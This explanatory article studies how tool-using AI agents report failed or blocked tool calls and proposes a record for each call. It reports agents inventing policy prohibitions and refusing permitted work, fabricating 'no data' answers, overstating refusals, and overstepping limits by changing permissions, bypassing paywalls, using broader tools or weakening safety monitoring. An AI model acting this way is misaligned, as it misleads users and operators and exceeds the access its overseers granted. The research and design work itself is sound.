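| Fabrication | Pull up another user's profile | "there is no profile data available" for this user |
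| False prohibition | Pull a patient's allergy history | The agent cannot access medical records "due to privacy and security protocols" |

Singh first used a neutral system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) that told the agent only to be a helpful assistant and use the right tool. Of the 480 runs, 84 ended in errors, mostly because Llama models called the tool repeatedly until they hit a limit. Of the 396 answers from the other runs, 43.2% were honest failure reports, 56.6% were fabrications and one (0.25%) was a false prohibition.

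Singh then added general privacy language to the prompt, telling the agent to "always prioritize user privacy and data security" and not to share "restricted, confidential, or unauthorized information". False prohibitions rose to 15 of 380 answers (3.95%), and all four models produced some. Singh describes this as a 15.6-fold increase, but that ratio depends on a single answer counted as a false prohibition under the neutral prompt. In that answer, the agent said that the task exceeded "the limitations of the functions" it had, and did not mention a policy.

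Nine of the 15 false prohibitions concerned medical records, and the other six concerned contracts, user profiles and HR records. Only two of the 30 requests asked for medical records, so at most 32 of the 380 answers were about them. The rate of false prohibitions was therefore at least 28% for medical records and at most 1.7% for everything else. Because most of the false prohibitions came from two requests, a different pair of medical questions might have given a quite different figure.

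### Whether the broken tool was the cause

Singh attributes these refusals to the privacy wording, which gives the model a ready excuse when a tool returns nothing. Under a neutral prompt, the model tends to say that there are no data. If the prompt has mentioned privacy, the model can blame privacy instead, which sounds most natural for records that people regard as private. The concentration of refusals in medical records fits this account. So does the agents' calling the tool before they refused, since an agent that believed a rule forbade the lookup would have had reason not to make the call.

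But Singh did not run the privacy prompt with working tools, a comparison that would test the explanation. If an agent received a complete allergy history and still refused to share it on privacy grounds, the broken tool would not be the cause of the refusal.

That behaviour would be over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because of something in the request itself. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. XSTest, a widely used test of over-refusal, attributes it to sensitivity to particular words rather than to their meaning. A false prohibition in Singh's sense instead depends on the tool's reply, and the agent would have answered the same request if the tool had worked. An operator can reduce over-refusal by changing the prompt or the model, but a false prohibition may mean that a tool needs fixing.

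There is some evidence that system prompts can cause refusals without any broken tool. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. They wanted to know whether a prompt helps a model tell the two apart or just makes it readier to refuse. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *FA* is the share of safe ones, the two quantities are

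d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. A higher *d′* means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. Prompts that emphasised refusing gave an average *c* of 0.302, compared with 0.553 for prompts that emphasised answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on *d′*. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, the change in *c* would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%.

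Singh's privacy wording may likewise have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looked sensitive. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test agents with tools, and they tested the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only about 30 requests each. Their results make this explanation plausible for Singh's agents but do not confirm it.

In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) gave three newer models 51 tasks, with and without a false compliance warning in the material that the agent read. When Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to put caution first, it still completed 96% of the tasks without the warning, but the share of tasks that the false warning stopped rose from 9.8% to 86.3%. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.4's completion of tasks without the warning from 88% to 71%. An instruction to be cautious can make one model more likely to obey a false restriction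 and another less likely to complete tasks even without one. Because Xiao supplied the false restrictions, the experiment doesn't show how often agents invent their own.

Another difficulty is that Singh's added wording contains a real rule against sharing confidential information. Singh acknowledges this and says the false part is the claim that the rule covers the particular record. Whether that claim is false is debatable for a patient's allergy history, especially as the prompt does not say who is asking. An agent that declined to share the history for this reason might be overcautious, but it would not have made up a rule. Saying that it *cannot access* the history is harder to defend, because the tool had accepted the request. Both answers also omit that the tool returned no history.

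### Whether the labels are right

Singh counts answers such as "no transactions found" as fabrication if the agent presents them as a real result. But a tool also returns an empty list when there are no matching records. Singh's requests include checking whether a customer had any returns or cancellations last year and whether an organisation has any open violations. For either request, "none" is a reasonable reading of `[]`. The fabrication label is fairer for a request such as an account balance, since an existing account must have one, and for the payload that contains only an error code. The 56.6% figure therefore includes both unsupported statements and reasonable readings of an ambiguous reply.

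This affects how to interpret the finding that false prohibitions became more common, but doesn't undermine it. Singh suggests that the privacy wording led the models to swap one unfaithful answer for another. But if some of the "no data" answers were reasonable, the wording may have led the models to replace reasonable answers with false ones, which would be worse.

In their experiment on unusable tool replies, Sethi and colleagues found that a judge who has not seen the tool's description can't tell whether the false-prohibition label applies to a refusal. Suppose a bank's tool returns account balances. If the agent says "I am not able to access account balances" after a corrupted reply, the statement is false, because the tool's description includes that function. But if a customer asks the same agent for a mortgage rate, "I can't look up mortgage rates" is a true statement about the tool.

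This is why Sethi and colleagues excluded questions outside the tool's purpose from their main results. The judging model had labelled some refusals of these questions as false prohibitions, but a person checked ten of the labels and found none correct. On the remaining 688 questions, the rate of false prohibitions was between 0% and 1.74%, depending on the prompt. The highest rate, about 12 answers, came from a neutral prompt with no privacy wording, so false prohibitions don't seem to require such wording. They also tried a second judging model, which never used the label, so a measured rate this low could easily depend on which judge is used.

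Singh told the judge that the tool had returned an empty or malformed payload, but did not include the tool's description in the judge's instructions. The one false prohibition under the neutral prompt is therefore doubtful, because the agent blamed the limits of its functions and may have been right. The privacy explanations are less doubtful, since no tool description contained a privacy rule. A person who labelled the 16 supposed false prohibitions without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with the judge on 15.

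### What the user and the operator see

A false prohibition misleads the user about what to do next. If the complaints service returns nothing and the agent says that company policy protects the complaints, the user may give up or spend a week seeking permission they already have, instead of trying again later or reporting the problem.

Singh is more concerned about the operator. An agent that declines to share a medical record on privacy grounds appears to be behaving well, so an operator who reads the conversation has little reason to suspect a broken database. The tool's envelope also reports success. In the Cursor case, the fault became widely known because annoyed customers compared notes in public, which may not happen with a company's internal agent.

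To find these cases, Singh proposes comparing each answer with the payload behind it. Software would flag an answer for human review if the payload was empty or malformed and the answer contained one of nine terms, such as "privacy", "not authorized" or "restricted". On the 396 answers under the neutral prompt, this rule raised no false alarms but missed the only false prohibition, which used none of the nine terms.

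The absence of false alarms is weak evidence for the rule, because agents under a neutral prompt rarely had reason to mention policy. Singh warns that an operator with real privacy rules would have to adjust the list of terms to avoid flagging legitimate refusals. The rule would also flag some careful answers. If a tool hides its denials, an agent that receives an empty list might truthfully say that there could be complaints it isn't permitted to see. A flag is best treated as a reason to check the tool, and a lack of flags doesn't show that the agent's explanations are true.

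Asking the agent to state separately whether the retrieval worked does not fully solve the problem. Sethi and colleagues saw answers that correctly marked the retrieval as failed but gave a false reason for the failure.

### Invented rules without a broken tool

Agents also invent rules when their instructions conflict. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, had GPT-4o act as a bank's customer-service agent that had to help with billing but could not open the billing records. As they removed honest ways to respond, the agent began to cite "audit restrictions" that its prompt did not contain. More often it invented technical trouble, such as a slow hand-off between two systems, and so reported a real restriction as a fault. It made up an obstacle of some kind in six of eight long conversations. The setting was highly artificial, though. A second model played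 an increasingly frustrated customer, and the prompts permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at this kind of answer.

A business incentive can also lead agents to invent a prohibition. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents whose employers would benefit from denying customers something they were owed. Before each conversation, the study used a neutral question to confirm that the model knew what the customer was owed. An agent might then refuse a refund by citing a made-up policy on opened packages. Agents cited false policies in 82% to 96% of their lies in every area except debt collection, although these figures include lies by agents explicitly told to deceive. With only the incentive, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of cases, GPT-5.5 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never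 did.

These agents had the relevant records and had shown that they understood them, so repairing a tool would not have helped. An operator who discovers an invented policy therefore needs to check what the agent received before deciding what went wrong. If the payload was empty, the tool is probably at fault. If the record was complete, the problem is more likely to be in the agent's instructions or the model itself.

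### Reading too much into one refusal

Sometimes a refusal is real but the agent overstates its scope. Suppose the complaints database returns a 403 for one customer's confidential complaint. If the agent tells the user it has no access to complaints, it has turned a denial about one record into a rule about all of them. It may then leave out complaints it is allowed to read.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) describes errors of this kind among agents that work for different people or organisations and have to deal with one another. In one run, a team needed the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, and only one agent had web access. Its restricted environment refused two calls to its page-fetching tool. The agent correctly told a colleague that its lookups had been blocked, but it also wrote "I have no confirmed match data without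 web access", although it did have web access. The team failed the task.

From the two refusals, the agent could have made a narrower report, saying that this tool had refused two requests and that it did not know whether the restriction went further. The person responsible for the system could then have said whether the block was deliberate and what it covered, which the agent could not tell from the refusals alone.

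One agent's overstatement can also spread to others. Across more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access, the others believed it and stopped trying, and one exchange ended with the conclusion that "nobody in this group has working internet/news access right now". Agreement among several agents is little evidence of a restriction if they are all repeating one agent's mistake. In a different run, two agents each tested their own connection and correctly concluded that they had no web access. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that such failures occur, so their study doesn't show how common this one is.

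## When agents treat a real prohibition as a fault

Suppose the complaints database blocks the agent from reading a customer's complaint because it is confidential. If the agent mistakes the block for a fault, it may try to fix it or work around it, and so read a complaint that someone decided it should not see. The agent should instead stop, tell the user what the database blocked, and, if the user still needs the complaint, ask someone who can grant access.

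An agent that mistakes a real prohibition for a fault can give users an answer they should not have. Because they got what they asked for, users are less likely to notice this error than the opposite one, in which an agent assumes a prohibition that does not exist and leaves them without an answer they could have had.

### What recovery tests reward

Reliability tests usually reward agents for overcoming obstacles, even when the obstacle is a rule. In their fault-injection experiment, Kaynar and colleagues made some files unreadable to the agent and normally blocked it from changing the permissions. When they ran 24 of these tasks without the block, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. They call changing the permissions "self-remediation" and count it as correct recovery.

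That description fits their sandbox, where the locked files were a planted fault and nobody had a reason to keep them private. But the agent saw an ordinary permission error, the same one it would have seen if an owner had locked the file on purpose. The grading can't record that an agent found the right answer by exceeding its authority. A developer who chose an agent by this score would favour the one best at removing restrictions.

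Kaynar and colleagues give more cautious advice elsewhere in the same paper. They tested a second model that supervises the agent, and its instructions are to use an alternative source or report that the data is unavailable if access is persistently denied. An agent that followed this advice and found no alternative would have scored worse than one that changed the permissions.

To make the change legitimately, the agent would need to know that the restriction was a mistake, or that the person it works for is entitled to lift it. It would also need to know that this person wants it lifted for this task, since a request to summarise some files doesn't obviously include changing who can read them. The error message doesn't establish any of this. Neither does the agent's technical ability to make the change, because an agent often runs under its user's account and inherits powers the user never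 meant to lend it. Unless the user has said something like "I locked that file by accident, so please unlock it", the agent should ask before making the change.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions like those companies place on network access, files and administrator powers. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw only errors. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable under the strictest policy, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs in which an agent failed after stopping early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. In the 200 restricted runs of two tasks that the researchers read, the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building software from source or finding substitute data.

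Many of these workarounds were probably harmless. The policy left some download sites open, and a company would presumably not mind an agent getting the same software from an approved site. Using substitute data is less clearly harmless. The scoring doesn't distinguish between the two, because it depends only on whether the finished work passes the task's tests.

Another seven tasks were impossible without breaking the policy. The best an agent could do was report this, but that would earn the same score as a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues wanted to measure how much restrictions hurt agents' performance. Their results are informative about that, but they don't show which agents respect a restriction.

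### Ordinary faults and wider access

Even a fault that has nothing to do with permissions can lead an agent to use more access than it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios in which an agent could choose among six tools, three with narrow powers and three with broader ones. Any of the six could do the job. To look up a meeting, for example, an agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open emails and files. The narrow tools sometimes failed with temporary faults such as connection errors.

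Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of the scenarios while an untried narrow one was still available. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it did so after trying one narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. The failures evidently made it more willing to use broad tools, though losing the connection to a calendar doesn't justify opening someone's email.

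These agents did not break an explicit rule, since the scenario offered them the broad tools, and using one after two failures may seem reasonable. But an operator who supplies a powerful tool for rare cases may not expect agents to use it for a brief network problem.

### Acceptable substitutes for a blocked resource

An agent that can't open a resource may be able to find the same information elsewhere. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this is acceptable. Its benchmark has 855 web tasks, most with a lasting barrier such as a dead link, a paywall, a login page or a ban on automated visitors. The right response depends on the best substitute the agent can reach.

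| Best substitute within reach | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same version | The published article in a university's archive | Answer from the copy |
| Another version of the same work | An early draft of the article | Answer, and disclose that the version differs |
| Only look-alikes | A different article with a similar title, or an upload of unknown origin | Give no answer, and report what blocked the resource |

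If only the user can remove the barrier, for instance by logging in, the agent should ask. A run also fails if the agent breaks the benchmark's access policy at any point, even if its answer is right. The policy forbids bypassing paywalls, disguising the agent's identity and opening pages that a site has closed to automated visitors, but it permits logging in with details the user has supplied.

On average, the 13 models completed 89.4% of the tasks without barriers. With barriers, they completed 43.7% in a simulated web and 63.4% in a replay of 180 real cases. They broke the access policy in 11.0% of the simulated runs and 17.7% of the replayed ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 broke it in 5.5% of simulated runs and 10.6% of replayed ones, compared with 28.7% and 42.1% for MiniMax 3.1 Flash.

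In the main tests, Liu and colleagues did not tell the agents about the policy. They argue that websites signal their own restrictions and that an agent should respect them by default. To see whether stating the rules helped, they gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the policy and a checklist for its final report. Its success on the simulated tasks with barriers rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, but its violations fell only from 11.0% to 8.3%. Not knowing the rules therefore seems to explain only a small part of this model's violations.

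The scheme works well for published material, but it needs care with private records. A publisher that charges for an article controls only its own copy, and the author may have lawfully placed another in a public archive. A confidentiality rule on a complaint, however, protects the complaint's contents, so a backup of the database is as off limits as the original, even if the agent's account can open it. Before using a substitute, an agent needs to know whether the restriction covers the information or only one way of getting it.

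### When the agent finds no rule

Often an agent receives no refusal, and nobody has told it what its limits are. Suppose a user asks it to send a complaint to an outside lawyer, and the agent finds nothing about this in the company handbook. Whether the agent has permission depends partly on what "permission" means.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it. It is strongly permitted if, in addition, an authority has considered it and decided to allow it. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, in *Normative Systems* (1971), defined the two in terms of what follows from a set of rules, *R*:

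- An act is weakly permitted if *R* does not imply that it is forbidden.
- An act is strongly permitted if *R* implies that it is permitted.

If the handbook is silent, sending the complaint is weakly permitted by the handbook but not strongly permitted.

Some legal theorists, notably Hans Kelsen, have held that the law has no real gaps because whatever it does not forbid is permitted. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that this principle is ambiguous. If "permitted" has its weak sense, the principle only means that what is not forbidden is not forbidden, which is true but gives no guidance. If it has its strong sense, the principle is a substantive claim about a particular set of rules, and it may be false. A legal system can make it true by adding a rule, such as the criminal law principle that there is no crime without a law against it. An employer can adopt the opposite rule and require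 approval for anything it has not expressly allowed. In either case, someone has to decide what the absence of a rule means, just as someone has to decide whether to apply the closed-world assumption to a database.

The agent may also not know what the rules are, a problem this debate sets aside. Its search of the handbook can fail for all the same reasons as its search for complaints. "I found no rule" is therefore a weaker claim than "no rule forbids this", which is weaker than "the company allows this". Finding no rule may be enough to justify a harmless, reversible step, such as drafting a letter to the lawyer. But if sending a confidential complaint outside the company turns out to be wrong, the harm can't be undone, so the agent should ask first.

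Agents often guess instead. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, and worded each request in 32 ways. Across five combinations of model and agent program, the agent changed the wrong thing, or more than the user intended, in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

The wording of the target mattered most. Among runs where the agent acted, 67.9% were safe and correct when the request named the target exactly, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest wordings, such as "the old one". Those wordings fitted several objects, so a guess was likely to be wrong. The agents could have asked which one the user meant, but how often they did varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7% of its runs in OpenCode. The possible damage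 had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system.

Users can't be expected to prevent this by listing every limit in advance. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely state which actions are off limits, so the agent has to infer the boundary from context. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

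### Missing rules on the web

Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and other uses, have long faced a simple version of this problem. A site's owner can publish a file named robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. In 2022, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a standard for these files, RFC 9309, which covers what a crawler should do when it can't get the file.

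| What happens when the crawler requests the file | What the crawler may do |
|---|---|
| The file arrives, and no rule in it matches the page | Fetch the page |
| The server returns a code from 400 to 499, such as 404 ("Not Found") | Fetch any page on the site |
| The server returns a code from 500 to 599, or the network fails | Nothing, because it must assume that the whole site is off limits |

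A 404 comes from a server that is working well enough to answer, so it is reasonable evidence that the site has published no rules, and the standard then allows the crawler to proceed. A 503 means that the server can't currently handle the request, and the site may well have rules that the crawler can't see. If the errors continue for a long time (the standard suggests 30 days), the crawler may proceed as if the robots.txt file did not exist or keep using an old copy.

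The division by status code is crude. The range from 400 to 499 includes 403, so a site that blocks access to its rule file counts as having no rules. It also includes 429, which means the crawler has sent too many requests and is poor evidence that no rules exist. According to Google's documentation, its crawlers treat 429 like a server error instead. Under the standard, the rules are not a form of access authorisation, so a missing file does not entitle a crawler to enter pages behind a login. It is debatable whether the rules should bind an agent that opens a single page for a user, since the standard is about crawlers, but *AgentHeal* counts ignoring them as a violation.

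The complaints agent could use the same distinction when it checks a company's policies. If the policy service works and has no entry on outside lawyers, the agent can follow the company's default for unlisted actions. If the service is down, the agent should hold off and tell the user that it could not check the policy, rather than report a prohibition it has no evidence for. A crawler that gets a 503 likewise has to behave as if there were a ban, but the error doesn't mean that there is one.

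The IETF has also been working on a standard way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content. The 2025 drafts of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* give each type of use one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. If a publisher has stated no preference, the value is unknown. Unlike RFC 9309, the drafts don't treat silence as permission. They don't specify what a system should do when the value is unknown, because the right default may depend on law or policy.

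### Whether agents follow limits they can see

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling agents the rules is enough to stop them crossing boundaries, using 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair contain the same request and differ in one fact about authority. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a member of staff. The memo's author is a verified colleague in one scenario and an unverified outsider in the other, so the agent should send the list in the first and refuse in the second. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

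Ten models attempted every pair with different amounts of information. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each result.

| What the model could see | Both right | Carried out both | Carried out neither | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about authority | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Who wrote each document | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| Which actions the system permits | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
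| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

Without information about authority, the model can't tell the two scenarios apart, so the 5.8% in the first row is luck. Full information raised the share of unauthorised requests models declined from 40% to 86%, but the share of authorised requests they completed stayed between 61% and 63%. Siu and colleagues calculated that a program that blocked every unauthorised action would raise the share of pairs passed to 63% but no higher, because blocking can't make an agent do what it wrongly declines to do.

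Siu and colleagues examined 500 cases in which models failed authorised requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive ("this is HR data", for example) and did not mention whether it had authority. In 12%, it claimed to lack an authorisation, which the system had not stated. These are false prohibitions, although no tool had failed. They rose from 4% of failures when models saw only who wrote each document to 15% when they saw everything, because some misread the list of permitted actions.

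Some failures had less to do with judgement. When the models had full information, 15% of failures occurred because the run reached the five-turn limit. Excluding those runs, the models completed 66.7% of authorised requests. The answer key also assumes that a verified colleague may give the agent tasks, which not every company would accept.

The models made different mistakes. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but declined only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three others declined at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 64.4% of pairs, and was the only model to decline more than 90% of unauthorised requests while completing more than 70% of authorised ones. Its result suggests that a model can be cautious and still be useful. All ten models date from before the summer of 2026, so newer ones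 may do better.

Models also have trouble working out what the limits should be. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthBench, which has 120 realistic tasks. For each one, a model must specify which files an agent may read, change or run, granting only the access the job needs (least privilege). Leading models often left out access that the task required and also granted access that was unnecessary or sensitive. Making them stricter or more lenient overall would therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Longer reasoning only made each model more consistent in the kind of error it already tended to make.

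Companies that let models write permissions should expect both kinds of mistake to affect other agents. If a model leaves out a file that a task needs, the agent doing the task will get a permission error that nobody intended.

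## How to record and report each outcome

An agent can't accurately report why a tool call returned no data if its tools send the same reply for every cause. Several widely used systems send different replies for a missing record, a fault and a refusal. The categories they use suggest what an agent should record after a tool call and what it should tell the user.

### Missing names in DNS

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as `example.com` into the numerical addresses that computers use. A program sends a name and the desired record type to a server called a resolver, which finds the answer. Four of the possible replies indicate why an answer is missing.

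| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NXDOMAIN | The name does not exist |
| NODATA | The name exists but has no record of the type requested |
| SERVFAIL | A problem prevented the server from processing the query |
| REFUSED | The server will not answer, as a matter of policy |

DNS has no separate code for NODATA. The server sends the success code with an empty answer, much like the complaints database. But DNS returns NXDOMAIN for a mistyped name. A complaints database might return `[]` both for a customer with no complaints and for an unassigned customer number, so a typing error could look like a clean record.

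Negative replies in DNS also expire. A resolver may store the answer that a name does not exist and reuse it, but only for a period that the domain's owner sets.

SERVFAIL covers many different problems, so IETF's *Extended DNS Errors*, also known as RFC 8914, lets a server add a more specific number and some free text. Four of the numbers concern deliberate refusals:

- "Blocked" means that the resolver's operator has put the name on a blocklist under its own security policy.
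- "Censored" means that someone other than the operator, such as a government, required the block.
- "Filtered" means that the client asked the operator to filter names like this one.
- "Prohibited" means that the client is not authorised to use the server in this way.

Users can lift a filter they requested, but not one a government imposed. The "Prohibited" code doesn't refer to the domain name, so an agent that received the code and reported "this website is prohibited" would be inventing a rule about the website. Software has trouble interpreting the free text, and IETF's *Structured DNS Error* (2026), a draft from July, proposes a structured format for explaining filtered replies.

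An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which can prove that a name does not exist. The owner of a domain can't sign a separate denial for every name that somebody might ask about. Instead, the owner sorts the existing names and signs a statement about each gap between them. If the name after `alice.example.com` is `carol.example.com`, the signed statement for that gap proves that `bob.example.com` does not exist. (A full proof must also rule out a wildcard, an entry that matches any name.)

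If the signatures fail the resolver's checks, the resolver returns SERVFAIL and can add the extended code "DNSSEC Bogus", so corrupted data produces an error instead of going unnoticed. Another code, "NSEC Missing", covers a reply that lacks both the requested data and the signed proof that the data doesn't exist.

Each of these proofs reveals the two names on either side of a gap, so a later version scrambles the names. The signature proves only that the domain's owner made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the owner left a name out by mistake, DNSSEC's proof that the name does not exist will still pass verification.

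### Undecided requests in XACML

In XACML, an access-rule language from the standards body OASIS, one program evaluates the rules and sends one of four decisions to a second program, which grants or refuses access.

| Decision | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Permit | The rules allow the access |
| Deny | The rules forbid the access |
| NotApplicable | No rule covers the request |
| Indeterminate | The program could not evaluate the request, perhaps because information was missing or a network error kept it from fetching a policy |

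A cautious owner can grant access only after a Permit. XACML calls this deny-biased enforcement. It protects the records, but the agent may receive the same "access denied" for the other three decisions. After a Deny, the agent can truthfully report that a rule forbids the access. After a NotApplicable, no specific rule forbids it, but the owner has chosen to refuse anything the rules don't cover. After an Indeterminate, the refusal comes from a fault.

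In all three cases the agent must respect the refusal, but the remedy differs. Someone may need to grant an exception after a Deny, write a rule after a NotApplicable, or repair the policy service after an Indeterminate. If the agent sees only "access denied", it should report the refusal and say that it doesn't know the reason.

### Error codes in gRPC

Programs often call one another through gRPC, an open-source framework that came from Google. Every call ends with a status code, including these:

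| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `NOT_FOUND` | The server did not find the thing requested |
| `PERMISSION_DENIED` | The caller may not carry out the operation |
| `UNAUTHENTICATED` | The caller has no valid credentials |
| `UNAVAILABLE` | The service is down, probably only for a short time |
| `DATA_LOSS` | Data has been lost or corrupted beyond recovery |

`UNAUTHENTICATED` separates an expired login from a lack of permission, which agents can easily confuse. A server can send `DATA_LOSS` only if some software has detected the damage, which limits the code's usefulness. For example, the database that misreads "open" would return a success code.

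The source of a status code matters too. According to gRPC's *Status Codes*, the gRPC library never generates `NOT_FOUND` or `DATA_LOSS`, so a program that receives either code got it from the application it called. But the client's own library can generate `PERMISSION_DENIED`, for example when a proxy between the client and the application returns a 403.

gRPC's documentation also attaches a next step to `UNAVAILABLE`. The caller should wait and try again, with longer delays each time, but only if repeating the call is harmless, because the server may already have acted on the first request.

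### What the Model Context Protocol leaves to free text

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The current version dates from July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification about tool calls, defines two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover malformed requests, unknown tools and server errors, and have numerical codes. Tool execution errors cover problems that arise once the tool has the request, and they set the field `isError` to true and explain the problem in text. The software around the model should pass tool execution errors to the model, but may leave out protocol errors.

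The specification has no standard code for telling a fault from a denial in a tool execution error. Adobe's *top level errors*, a guide for developers, lists missing resources, insufficient permissions and database failures as causes of the same type of error. Tools seem to add little information of their own. *The MCP Failure Gap* (2026), a blog post about a paper by Mehan, reports that Mehan found 12 places where a sample of tool code constructed an error, and all 12 used only `isError` and text.

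A tool that fails to report an error also appears to have succeeded. LLDB, a debugging program that supports MCP, treats a missing `isError` as false. Results also have a `resultType` field, which is usually `"complete"`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines this value to mean that the request completed successfully and the result contains the final content. Because the value describes the call rather than the data, a tool may attach it to the first 100 of 343 records.

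The specification has no code for a timeout in the client's own software, but it calls on developers to make such an error clearly distinguishable from one sent by the server. The distinction shows whether the client stopped waiting or the service reported a failure. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to send the call again as a new request. Resending is fine for a search but risky for a tool that files complaints, for the reason gRPC gives.

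MCP deals with ambiguous empty replies more directly for resources, which are files and other data that a server offers at a fixed address. Alexander (2026) points out in *Standardize Resource Not Found Error Code* that an empty list could mean either that a resource is empty or that it does not exist. The accepted proposal requires servers to return an error, not an empty list, when a resource does not exist. It also sets a single error code to replace the four used across eight software libraries. That code is the general one for invalid parameters, which also covers unknown tools, so a client needs the accompanying message to know what was missing. The ban on ambiguous empty lists does not cover tool results, so a complaints tool may still return `[]`.

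Denials can be much more informative. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies that a server reached over the web should respond with a 403 when a request exceeds the client's permissions. The response should include the label `insufficient_scope` and a list of the permissions needed. A client acting for a user should then normally request those permissions through the official login process. The agent therefore knows that it was denied access and how to request it properly. But this part of the specification is optional, and tools that run as local programs should not use it. A developer's forum post, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, notes that OpenAI's documentation tells developers to put the same kind of denial inside the tool's result. An agent may therefore receive the denial as a 403 or as ordinary text.

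MCP does have room for something better. A tool can return structured data in a field called `structuredContent` and publish a schema for it, which the server must then follow. The schema could list the permitted outcomes and require the tool to choose one. A complaints tool might reply like this, in shortened form:

`{"resultType": "complete", "isError": false, "structuredContent": {"complaints": [], "outcome": "not found, coverage unknown"}}`

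Many tools don't use the field. *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, which examined 22 open-source servers in June 2026, found that GitHub's server sent only text and had no output schemas. At least one other project had written schemas, but its wrapper removed them before they reached the client. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) mentions improvements to result types among the current priorities, so later versions of MCP may offer more.

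### A record for each tool call

None of these vocabularies is enough for the complaints agent. XACML covers only permission, gRPC has no code for an incomplete search, and DNSSEC can prove an absence only because each domain has an owner who can list all its names. The record below combines their distinctions. It is not an existing standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Field | What it contains |
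|---|---|
| Question asked | The user's question and the exact call the agent sent |
| Source and coverage | The collection searched, the account, filters and time of the search, and anything known about what the search leaves out |
| Observed reply | The envelope and payload exactly as they arrived, or "no reply within 30 seconds" |
| Outcome | One of the six outcomes in the next table |
| Evidence for the outcome | For example, a stated total, a positive control or an error code |
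| Who stated the cause | The cause, and whether it came from the tool, another program, a document, a person or the agent's own inference |
| Next step | What the agent will do, or whom it will ask |

The outcome determines what the agent may do next.

| Outcome | When it applies | Permitted next step |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The reply contains the thing sought, and nothing casts doubt on it | Answer, and name the source |
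| Verified absent | The search worked and covered everything relevant | Report the absence and the time of the search |
| Not found, coverage unknown | The search returned nothing, but may have missed something | Run a positive control, search more widely within existing permissions, or ask the data's owner what the search covers |
| Failed | The call produced no usable result | Repeat a harmless call a few times with growing delays, or use another permitted source |
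| Content suspect | Something contradicts the reply, or part of it is missing or damaged | Leave it out of the answer, check it another way, and tell the tool's owner |
| Denied | A system refused access | Stop, report the refusal, and offer to ask someone who can grant access |

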